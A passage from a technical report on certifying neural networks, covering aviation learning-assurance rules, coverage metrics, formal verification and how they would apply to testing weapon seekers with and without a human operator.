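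The developer writes requirements, refines them into detailed ones and traces each to its code and tests, as in the desk checks of the made-up heat rule. Engineers then measure which code the tests ran and must explain or remove any the tests missed. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

None of these levels corresponds to a failure rate, because testing cannot demonstrate the very low rates that regulators want for the most critical parts. Regulators accept disciplined engineering instead. Decades of flights support their judgement, although they don't show how much each objective contributes to safety.

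### Why nobody can trace a network's weights

Suppose a program uses images from an aircraft's camera to report where the runway is. If the program is hand-written, some lines of code detect long straight edges and others compare the angles between them, and an engineer can trace each line to a requirement. A neural network might instead have a million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them contribute to every answer, so an engineer cannot identify which ones detect edges.

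*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains that a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data, not from written requirements. It adds that measuring which code the tests ran tells testers little, because one image can exercise the whole network. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, written jointly by the American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, analyses why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI.

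The weights are difficult to certify, but the code that multiplies pixels by them is ordinary software that engineers can develop under DO-178C.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, which runs down from requirements to parts and back up through tests of the parts to a test of the whole. In 2019 and 2020 EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the result. In March 2024 EASA published guidance that lists the objectives for each step and the evidence it expects. One of Daedalean's cases was a landing aid, so the runway finder is a convenient example.

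Developers first list the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then derive a more detailed list for the learned part, called its operational design domain. For the runway finder, this list might include distances from 100 metres to five kilometres, the height of the sun, rain, and camera blur caused by vibration. Ranges can depend on one another, so the list might include heavy rain only at short distances. Developers may also train the network on a slightly wider range than the aircraft needs. This step produces the list, a review of it by specialists, and written requirements for the data.

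Next, developers collect images across the listed conditions, label them and divide them into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers compare versions of it on the validation set and save the test set for the final evaluation. They also keep records that let an outsider trace each image to its source and repeat every change made to it. For safety-related systems, EASA wants no image in the test set to appear in the other two. That rule alone would not keep out the nearly identical images Shaya warned about.

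Before training, developers write down the type of network, the error measure they will minimise and the results they expect. Afterwards they file the training records and show that repeating the process gives a similar network. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service.

Developers then evaluate the trained network on the test set. They also check that ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt its outputs, and test it on extreme conditions, images from outside the domain and deliberately misleading images. If it fails and they change the data or the training, they may need a new test set, because repeated attempts on the same one make a lucky pass more likely. For example, if a network that is not good enough has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and developers try 20 such networks on the same test with independent results, the chance that at least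 one passes is 64 percent.

Developers then have to move the network from the training computers to the aircraft's computer, often rounding its weights to fewer digits. They rerun the same test set there and explain any difference in the results. DO-178C covers the software, but EASA notes that graphics processors, the chips most often used for neural networks, will need their own guidance.

Finally, a separate check of the data and the learning confirms that the list of conditions was right, that the three data sets met their requirements and that every requirement has a test. EASA also wants the evaluation to cover every pair of values from different conditions. The five conditions in the earlier seeker example make 6,250 combinations but only 350 such pairs, and 50 well-chosen combinations include them all. Testing those 50 would show whether the seeker fails in woodland at a steep angle,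 but could miss a failure that occurs only when it is also raining.

### Complete data and representative data

Data are complete if they cover every condition on the list. Developers can check this by dividing each condition into ranges, which splits the domain into boxes, and counting the images in each box. Six conditions with five ranges each make 15,625 boxes, so 20 images per box would require 312,500 images.

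Data are representative if conditions appear in them as often as they will in use. For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, standard statistical tests can compare the two distributions. A data set can be complete without being representative. For example, a network that finds the runway in 99 percent of ordinary images and 80 percent of images with snow will score 89.5 percent on a test set with equal numbers of both. If only 1 percent of real approaches have snow, it will be right 98.8 percent of the time in use. Developers therefore need many snow images to measure the network's accuracy in snow, and must then weight the results by how often snow occurs.

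Both checks depend on someone having listed the right conditions. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible image background. It suggests that developers also use a program that estimates whether a set of images belongs to the domain, and that they first test it on sets that do and sets that don't. Such a program might detect an unfamiliar kind of landscape, but it depends on good examples of the domain.

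### What a generalisation bound promises

Developers can measure a network's error rate on its training data, but they need to know its error rate in use. A generalisation bound limits the difference between the two, with a stated confidence. EASA asks developers to provide one and gives this classic example:

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training images and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, for example 0.05. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that such a model could fit whatever their labels. The engineer who scores the band along a vehicle's side adjusts only a threshold. She can always place it to match the label of one image, but with two images she fails if the lower-scoring vehicle is labelled "tracked" and the higher-scoring one "wheeled". Her rule therefore has a VC dimension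 of 1. A rule that adds up nine measured features with adjustable weights and compares the total with an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 10. The VC dimension of common neural networks is typically at least the number of weights.

| VC dimension | Gap with 10,000 training images | Gap with 1,000,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 8.9 points | 1.1 points |
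| 1,000 | 55 points | 8.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | No useful limit | 83 points |

In the last case, a network that is wrong on 2 percent of its training images could be wrong on up to 85 percent of images in use, far worse than guessing between two classes. Developers would need about 124 billion labelled images to reduce the gap between the two error rates to one percentage point. Real networks usually do much better, because the formula allows for the worst model of that type that training could have produced. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data, though it expects that tighter ones may appear.

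Developers can also use a separate test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the size of the network. The simplest version is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which gives 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 test images. The formula for clean runs gives such a bound for a seeker that makes no mistakes. Both kinds of bound assume that the data are a random sample of the conditions in use, and a tighter formula would still need that assumption. Black-box testing of weapons fails because it relies on the same assumption.

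### Authority and consequence

EASA sorts systems into levels by how much authority the person keeps. The evidence it expects depends on that level and on how bad a failure would be. The examples in the last column apply EASA's levels to weapons, which are outside its remit.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Comparable weapon function |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | A person decides and acts, with information (1A) or suggestions (1B) from the system | A display that highlights vehicles, or proposes one to attack |
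| 2A and 2B | The system may decide and act, but a person oversees everything and can override it at any time | A seeker that selects a vehicle while an operator watches its picture and can take over |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely | A bomb that chooses a vehicle itself, with a crew able to call it off |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | The same bomb without a datalink |

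Some objectives apply only at or above a certain level. The 2024 guidance goes up to Level 2, where a person remains accountable for the operation. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Comments on the proposal closed in August. EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0 for systems that process information without any link to decisions.

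How much authority a system has is largely separate from how serious its failures would be. A system that only informs a pilot can still be critical if the pilot has no other way to notice its mistakes. In ordinary systems, designers can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level than the function it serves, because another part would catch its errors. EASA does not allow that inside a learned component. It will also initially refuse neural networks at levels A and B, because it lacks accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives at those levels.

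### Trials on real systems

To find out which objectives developers can meet, EASA commissioned a two-year project from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues report its findings on three aviation cases. One network transcribed air traffic controllers' speech in various accents, with a target of at most 10 percent wrong words. Another inspected aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target of 95 percent accuracy. The third reproduced the tables that a collision avoidance system for drones uses to choose manoeuvres.

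The team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for checking whether data are complete and representative, and tried the most promising. No method measured either property directly. Each gave partial hints that experts had to interpret, and those for the speech data were not useful. Consistent with the table above, generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Proofs that small disturbances cannot change an answer mostly worked only near particular inputs, except for some small networks.

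Belkacem and colleagues also warn that a technical score can miss what the user needs. The errors of a damage detector with 95 percent accuracy may be spread evenly or concentrated on one kind of damage. Likewise, an overall accuracy score would not show that a seeker makes most of its errors on one type of lorry.

The drone case is the least like a seeker because its tables supply the right answer for every entry, so developers can compare the network with all of them. No such table exists for pictures of half-hidden vehicles.

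Daedalean's second project with EASA concerned a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues concluded that the guarantees from development hold only if the system also checks during flight that its input resembles the data it was developed for. They also studied how a network can lose performance when it is transferred to the aircraft's computer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, point out that neither Daedalean project covered changes to a network after certification.

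### The American route and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works product by product, agreeing with a company, in a document called an issue paper, how the company will show that its product meets the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the case of Collins Aerospace, which built a small network to suggest better cruising altitudes to pilots, for example to save fuel. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to use without much risk. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, its data and training procedure, and its test results, and the FAA approved the method. The network replaced a slow calculation, so here too developers had a trustworthy answer to compare it with.

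The two regulators also emphasise different evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the planned joint standard concentrates on how developers work and too little on the finished network. It wants developers to set requirements for the network's precision, its expected error and the confidence in that figure, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, the completeness of its data, and its sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Sensitivity is the same quantity as the limit L that testers need to judge conditions between two tested ones. The FAA's approach is closer to how armed forces judge a seeker, but a developer who cannot calculate L for a network will have difficulty meeting the FAA's requirement too.

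SAE International and EUROCAE hope to combine the two approaches in one standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee began work in 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples, stop learning before use, and whose failure would be no worse than level C. The first issue leaves out information security and human factors. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming for publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports with worked cases and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

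In Europe, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each field of aviation.

### Objectives that developers cannot verify

Critics of the European process accept its general outline but dispute some of its objectives. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, report the complaint that developers can verify some objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. Completeness is a plausible example of an objective that developers cannot verify, because they would have to know every relevant condition to prove that their images cover them all. Developers can verify generalisation bounds for deep networks only by experiment, at least for now, because the theoretical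 bounds are too loose.

Regulators have partly anticipated this. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. Excluding levels A and B limits the harm if the evidence is weaker than it looked. Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining statistical tests, mathematical proofs and expert judgement, since each covers weaknesses of the others.

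Christensen and colleagues propose adding an operations phase to the process, in which developers would collect data in service, find conditions they had missed, and use them to improve the next version. This approach suits aircraft because the missing conditions will eventually turn up. It does not protect passengers on the first flight that meets such a condition, so it works best for systems whose mistakes a pilot can correct.

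The complaint about experiments matters less for weapons, which armed forces judge mainly by experiment. An objective that developers cannot verify at all is a more serious problem, because an official who sees it signed off could believe the question is settled.

### The same process for a seeker

Much of the process would transfer easily to a weapon. Developers could list the target types, viewing angles, ground and weather the network is designed for, and record where every image came from. Had the developers of a classifier trained on MSTAR listed the ground as a condition, they would have had a reason to image every vehicle on every kind of ground, and so to notice that the ground indicated which vehicle was in the image. Developers could also form the test set from whole rounds of captive flights over places absent from the training data. Engineers could replay recorded sensor data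 through the weapon's own computer to check the network after its transfer, without dropping any bombs.

Other steps rely on a cooperative environment. Runways have standard markings and published positions, and airports want pilots to find them. An opposing army hides its vehicles, and may change how it does so once it learns what the weapon responds to. If it does, the conditions the seeker faces depend on the seeker itself, and a generalisation bound calculated from earlier images no longer applies. Testing on misleading images is still worthwhile.

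The process also assumes fairly stable data. Runways seldom change, but an army in a long war repairs, repaints and adds armour to its vehicles, and brings in new ones. Developers may also start with few real images of an opponent's vehicles. EASA allows simulated images to supplement real ones, but a test set made mainly of simulations would be weak evidence because, as Camus and colleagues found, results can depend on the choice of simulator.

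A runway-detection system that detects an unfamiliar image can warn the pilot, who lands by other means. After a weapon is released, its seeker can at best abort the attack. That protects bystanders if the check for unfamiliar images works, but the weapon is lost and the target survives.

The gap between airliners and weapons is widest in service experience. A hundred airliners that each land four times a day make 146,000 landings a year, and each landing can be checked against the runway's surveyed position. Armed forces release far fewer guided bombs, and may be unable to establish what a bomb hit in combat. They could narrow the gap by recording what seekers detect while aircraft carry them on training flights. If no tanks are nearby, any "tank" detected on a motorway is an error. This would provide thousands of observations of real lorries, though only on home roads.

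The severity of a seeker's errors is a further obstacle to applying aviation standards to weapons. A seeker that mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier can kill everyone on board, an outcome that would put comparable aircraft software at level A or B. EASA does not yet accept neural networks at those levels, and the first issue of the joint standard won't cover them. An armed force may reasonably set its own levels, since it accepts risks in war that an airline does not, but it could not cite the aviation standard as evidence that the process is strict enough for this use.

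Learning assurance could still reduce the number of test runs, because the conservative Bayesian calculation requires fewer when an assessor can justify confidence in a seeker beforehand. For a network, records of careful data collection and training are the closest substitute for readable logic, but assessors can still only guess how much confidence those records justify. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals only at the end of 2025, so networks developed this way have hardly any service record.

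## Coverage metrics for learned models

Assessors could judge records of data and training more easily if developers also showed how thoroughly the tests had exercised the network. For written code, engineers measure this by coverage, the share of branches or conditions that the tests exercised. If the tests ran 19 of 20 branches, engineers can read the last one and either write a test for it or delete it, so knowing which branch is untested is more useful to them than the figure of 95 percent. Coverage also has a maximum, which gives testers a stopping point, and adding a test never lowers it.

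Code coverage is of little use for assessing a neural network, because one image can exercise almost all of the code. Seif and colleagues judge line and branch coverage inadequate for machine learning. Researchers have looked for substitute metrics based on the network's internal activity, the distance between test images and training images, and the combinations of conditions that the images show.

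### Counting active neurons

A neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, often zero if the sum is negative. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 50 test images activate 620 of a network's 1,000 neurons, coverage is 62 percent, and another image that activates 15 new neurons raises it to 63.5 percent. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58, 76 and 84 percent of the neurons in three networks, so the measure seemed to reveal gaps that code coverage missed.

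Later measures are more detailed. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 during training, k-multisection coverage divides that range into, say, ten sections and counts those that the tests reach. Outputs of 0.4, 0.9 and 4.6 would cover two of the ten. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as 12. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another group of measures, modelled on aviation's strictest code test, which check whether a change of sign in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues provide a tool that calculates six such measures and try it on networks including TaxiNet, which helps an aircraft follow a taxiway.

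Neuron coverage guides further testing less well than code coverage does. An engineer can look up the purpose of an untested branch of code, but an inactive neuron might respond to snow, to a vehicle missing from the test set or to nothing useful, so testers don't know which flight to add. Full coverage would not be reassuring either, because a network that recognises the field instead of the vehicle could still have every neuron active. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, objected that structural coverage of a network reaches 100 percent too easily and cannot detect unintended behaviour or insufficient data. The digit results show that 100 percent is not always easy to reach, but the other two objections apply to all the measures above.

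### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Early experiments suggested that test sets with higher neuron coverage revealed more errors. But researchers had often built those sets by searching for adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this search, rather than the higher coverage, probably explained the additional errors.

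Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, tested neuron coverage by generating images that raised it. The resulting test sets detected fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards particular classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that coverage reveals little about a network's resistance to small changes in its input. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Briand (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, add that a measure can be sensitive to adversarial images but poor at finding faults on natural ones. Natural images matter more for a seeker's ordinary mistakes, though an enemy might use adversarial ones.

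Results since then have been mostly discouraging. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao et al., 2025) summarises 19 empirical studies. Because larger test sets tend to have both higher coverage and more errors, one study compared sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images, and found that neuron coverage did not rise with the number of errors. Another found that coverage-guided generators detected fewer errors than a direct search for adversarial images. A 2025 study found correlations for some measures, but they changed with the size of the test set and the data. Neuron coverage rises as a test set includes more classes, especially when it starts with few, but testers can count classes without examining the network's internals.

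Guo and colleagues also conclude that structural measures do not capture what testers care about, including performance on kinds of data that were absent from the network's training. An armed force therefore has no basis for estimating accuracy in the field from a coverage percentage.

A 2026 review by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, shows that even the basic properties of coverage are hard to carry over to learned models. It examined Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how widely neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. For a single neuron, the measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give 100. Adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the value to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. The measure's designers addressed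 this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Running the +5 and −5 tests first gives 62.5, while running them last gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of test images, the lowest value was up to 10 percent below the highest.

In one study, researchers made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Slightly altered images, which did not change the original network's answers, exposed 46. The Neural Coverage metric was designed on the assumption that the ordinary images must be better. Researchers use artificial faults like these because nobody has compiled a comprehensive collection of real ones.

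### Distance from the training data

Distance measures are based on the idea that good tests should include inputs unlike the training data. Testers run an image through the network, record the outputs of one layer and compare them with those from the training images. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, expresses the difference in standard deviations to account for how much each neuron normally varies.

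Surprise coverage measures how widely test images vary in their distance from the training data. Suppose that for training images of lorries one neuron averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, another averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. An image that produces 7 and 2 is two standard deviations from the average lorry. An image that produces 5 and 3 is ten standard deviations away, although its outputs differ from the average by less in absolute terms. To calculate coverage, testers divide the range of distances from zero to a chosen maximum into sections and find the percentage that contain a test image. With ten sections from 0 to 10, images at distances of 0.5, 0.8, 2.3 and 6.1 fall into three sections, so coverage is 30 percent.

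These measures have done better than neuron coverage. In the comparison of equal-sized sets, surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, and a separate study summarised by Guo and colleagues found it more indicative of errors on natural images. Distance can be calculated without labels, so testers could use it to decide which images to label first. They could search hundreds of hours of captive-carry recordings for the frames furthest from the training data. The evidence on this use is mixed. One study found distance better at ranking likely errors than the network's own uncertainty, while others found uncertainty better than the coverage measures they tried.

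The distance is calculated from the network's own outputs, so it can miss the failures that matter. If a network has learned to recognise a field, an unfamiliar lorry in that field may produce much the same outputs as a familiar one, and so a small distance. A large distance is a good reason to inspect an image, but a small one is weak evidence that the network will classify it correctly. The percentage is also flawed, because filling the most distant sections may require images that no seeker would ever see.

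### Counting combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage is calculated from the conditions in the data, without examining the inside of the network. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of a given number of values that appear in a data set. For pairs, "tank in snow" is one combination and "tank in woodland" is another.

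Suppose a seeker must recognise 4 target types from 8 aspects (the side of the vehicle facing it) and 3 viewing angles, in 4 seasons, against 5 backgrounds and at 3 levels of concealment. That makes 5,760 combinations. At the SDB II programme's average of one captive run every 13 minutes, flying each once would take about 1,250 hours, more than two and a half times the hours that programme flew.

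Covering every pair of values, as EASA asks of aviation developers, takes far fewer runs. There are 295 pairs, and each run includes 15 of them. The 8 aspects and 5 backgrounds form 40 pairs, and each run includes only one of those, so the testers need at least 40 runs. Forty well-chosen runs cover all 295 pairs and would take under nine hours, but they leave most combinations of three or more values untested.

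| Values that must appear together | Number of combinations | Fewest runs that could cover all of them | Most that 40 runs can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 295 | 40 | 100% |
| 3 | 1,677 | At least 160 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,248 | At least 640 | 11% |
| All 6 | 5,760 | 5,760 | 0.7% |

A network might mistake one type of vehicle for another only when it views the vehicle from the rear in woodland. Target type, aspect and background form 160 combinations, and the 40 runs cover 40 of them, so they would miss three in four failures of this kind. If the failure also required winter, they would miss 15 in 16. The runs test each combination they cover only once, which is little evidence if the network fails there only some of the time. Even 40 runs without a mistake would be consistent with an overall error rate as high as about 7 percent.

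Testing pairs of conditions works well when failures depend on only one or two conditions. Engineers can often check this for a written rule. The made-up heat rule uses the difference between engine heat and background temperature, so testers know they must test those two in combination. If a third condition matters, it appears in the rule. A network's developers cannot read off which conditions act together, so they have less reason to stop at pairs.

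The count is also useful for training data. If developers photographed each of four vehicle types on a background of its own, the data would cover only 4 of the 20 pairs of type and background. They could see from this figure that a network could learn the ground instead of the vehicle. But this depends on how finely they sort the backgrounds. If they list four different fields as "grass", the grass column looks complete and the count no longer shows the gap. Developers must also divide continuous quantities such as angles into ranges before counting. A range from 15 to 45 degrees would count as covered after a few images at 15 degrees, although Shaya's radar networks lost accuracy over much smaller gaps.

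*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a variant that compares two data sets by finding the combinations one has and the other lacks, whereas most machine learning compares probability distributions. Suppose images from a likely area of operations contain 150 pairs of values, and 30 of those pairs never occur in the training data. The difference is 30 out of 150, or 20 percent, and the developers have a list of 30 conditions to photograph. The measure ignores frequency, so one image of a tank in snow counts as much as a thousand.

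Some evidence suggests that this kind of coverage helps. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. In Shaya's radar experiments, adding a third training angle between 15 and 60 degrees raised accuracy at an angle still missing from the training data, without increasing the total number of training images. Kim and colleagues note that coverage measured by a related method, which compresses images into a few learned features and then counts combinations of those features, correlated strongly with fault detection. Because learned features have no names, a gap among them does not show testers which conditions to fly. Critics have also disputed some uses of combinatorial coverage in deep learning, and none of these results lets testers predict accuracy from a given level of coverage.

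### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a defined region, including untested ones. For example, suppose a toy network takes two pixel brightnesses as input, 0.6 and 0.4. One neuron outputs the first brightness minus the second, and another outputs their sum minus 0.5. Both replace negative results with zero. The score is the second output plus twice the first, which is 0.9 for this image, and a score above 0.2 means "tracked vehicle".

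If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, the first neuron outputs at least 0.1 and the second at least 0.4, so the score is at least 0.6. This calculation proves that all of the infinitely many images in the range get the same answer.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the separate minimums are 0 and 0.1, which give a score of only 0.1, and the proof fails. But no single image produces both minimums. The lowest possible score is 0.3, when both pixels are at 0.4, so the answer never changes. An exact method finds this by treating the first neuron's positive and zero outputs as separate cases. With 30 such neurons there can be about a billion cases. Verification tools rule out many of them early, but the work can still grow quickly, and image networks often have many thousands of neurons.

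Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions* describes a more suitable use of verification tools. Researchers used two of them to evaluate ten properties of a collision-avoidance system, each concerning an encounter with a nearby aircraft whose starting position was uncertain. A system like this takes a few physical quantities as inputs, such as distance and heading, so engineers can define in plain terms the range of inputs they want to check.

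For images, the region usually consists of all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a tiny amount. This covers faint sensor noise and some adversarial changes, but not many changes that a soldier would consider minor. Moving a vehicle sideways by one pixel can greatly change the brightness along its edges, and turning it by ten degrees or covering it in mud changes the image even more. A weapon programme would want proof that the network recognises, for example, a tank under a net, but this would require a mathematical description of every such image, which engineers do not have. The usual proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same within the region, not that the answer is correct, so it can hold for an image of a bus that the network labels as an armoured carrier.

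### A US Navy proposal for an object detector

*An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (Lyon, 2022) adapts naval airworthiness testing to a neural network that detects objects. Lyon, a US Navy commander, wrote that no military airworthiness policy at the time set out how to produce evidence about a neural network. The example is a drone that refuels in the air and must use a camera to find the drogue, a basket 27 inches across at the end of a tanker's hose. The paper proposes a method but reports no test results. The method relies on formal methods, ordinary detection scores and a list of operating conditions, and does not use neuron, distance or combinatorial coverage.

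Lyon borrowed the form of the list from the American road safety agency's work on automated cars, which sorts conditions under headings such as weather, objects and operational limits. Testers could count combinations of conditions from such a list, though Lyon does not go that far. For proofs, the study cites DeepSafe, which groups training inputs with the same label into clusters and tries to prove that every input within a cluster's radius gets that label. This covers more than proofs about single images do, but still only inputs near the training data.

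The detection scores depend on intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lyon set a minimum of 0.95 for a correct detection. For boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, a sideways error of two pixels scores 0.96 (98/102) and passes, while an error of three pixels scores 0.94 and fails. Such precision matters when a probe has to enter a basket. For a seeker, a well-placed box with the wrong label is usually worse than a small position error. Lyon warns that the standard summary score can hide such differences and recommends reporting six types of error separately, including a correct position with the wrong class.

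After applying the formal methods, engineers would test the system in simulators and the laboratory, then in flight on a substitute aircraft, and finally on the drone. The camera and network could also run in the background during ordinary refuelling flights by crewed aircraft. Nobody can label video during a flight, so engineers would calculate the scores afterwards. Parry, Costello and colleagues later demonstrated a similar framework with data from the US Naval Academy and a trained detection model.

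Refuelling is an easier case than target recognition. Lyon considers adversarial interference unlikely so close to a friendly tanker, but says that testers of target recognition must allow for it. The proposal also assumes a separate, proven safety system that detects problems and switches the drone to a recovery mode. Lyon thinks a cleared network may still fail on its first day in service under a condition nobody tested, much as a pilot can pass the refuelling course and then fail to refuel on deployment.

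## How a human decision changes what the classifier must prove

Lyon's refuelling drone relies on a separate safety system to take over when the network goes wrong. In many weapons, a person does that job. In aided target recognition, the machine proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack them. In automatic target recognition, the machine classifies targets itself, and a weapon may act on the result without a further human decision. If a person reliably rejects the machine's mistakes, a less accurate classifier can meet the same requirement, and testers can show that it does with far fewer runs.

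### Who selects the target

American policy separates weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. If an operator sends a weapon to attack any T-72 it finds in a valley, the weapon is selecting the target, however well it recognises T-72s.

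Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Four classes skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only equipment
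- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Weapons exempt from the autonomous weapon review still have to pass the ordinary tests. The exemptions are broad. A Pentagon spokesperson said that, as of March 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

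A weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how an armed force intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same drone with the same classifier could therefore be semi-autonomous in one unit and autonomous in another.

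The semi-autonomous category also combines two arrangements that are very different for a tester. The Altius operator decides after the machine has classified the target, and so can correct a mistake. When a crew picks out a vehicle and then releases a bomb that has to find it again, the crew decides first and can correct a later misclassification only if it is still watching and can call off the attack. The directive counts some homing munitions of this second kind as semi-autonomous, depending on what else is likely to be in the acquisition basket. The calculation that follows applies only when a person decides after seeing the machine's classification.

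### Two short tests instead of a long one

Suppose a contract allows a weapon to attack at most 0.1 percent of the non-targets it encounters. To demonstrate this at 95 percent confidence, a classifier that acts alone must complete 2,995 test runs past non-targets without causing an attack.

Suppose an operator sees every cue and rejects 95 percent of the false ones. The weapon attacks a lorry only if the classifier declares it a target and the operator accepts the false cue. If the classifier errs on 2 percent of lorries, the combined rate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent. Demonstrating the classifier's 2 percent error rate takes 149 runs without an error. Demonstrating that the operator accepts no more than 5 percent of false cues takes 59 false cues, all of them rejected. The total is 208 trials, about a fourteenth of the original number.

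These are two separate claims at 95 percent, so testers can be only about 90 percent confident that both limits hold. Raising each claim to 97.5 percent would fix this, but would take 183 trials for the classifier and 72 for the operator. Testers can be more confident in the contract's combined rate, because if the classifier erred on 2 percent of lorries and the operator accepted 5 percent of the errors, both tests would show no failures only about once in 400 attempts.

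Getting enough false cues is a bigger difficulty. A classifier that mistakes 2 percent of lorries for tanks must be shown about 2,950 lorries to produce 59 false cues, which is almost the number of runs that the calculation was meant to avoid. Testers can save runs only by getting false cues more easily, for example by searching old recordings or by marking ordinary lorries as tanks on the operator's screen.

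### When the same lorry fools both

When testers mark ordinary lorries as tanks to see whether the operator rejects them, they rely on the second assumption, that the errors are independent. They are assuming that the operator is as good at rejecting the classifier's real mistakes as at rejecting the ones they made up.

Suppose one lorry in ten has a tall canvas cover. The classifier mistakes 20 percent of the covered lorries for tanks and none of the others, so its overall error rate is 2 percent. The operator accepts half of the false cues on covered lorries and none on the others. If testers put false cues on lorries at random, the operator will accept 5 percent of them, and the combined error rate will appear to be 0.1 percent. But in use, every false cue is on a covered lorry, so the operator accepts half. The true combined rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent, which is ten times the limit.

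Multiplying the classifier's error rate by the operator's acceptance rate is always valid if the acceptance rate is the share of the classifier's own false cues that operators accept. If an operator accepts half of them, the classifier would have to show an error rate of 0.2 percent to meet the contract, which takes 1,497 runs without an error.

### How often people accept wrong cues

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that people can favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Experiments have produced very different estimates of how often this happens.

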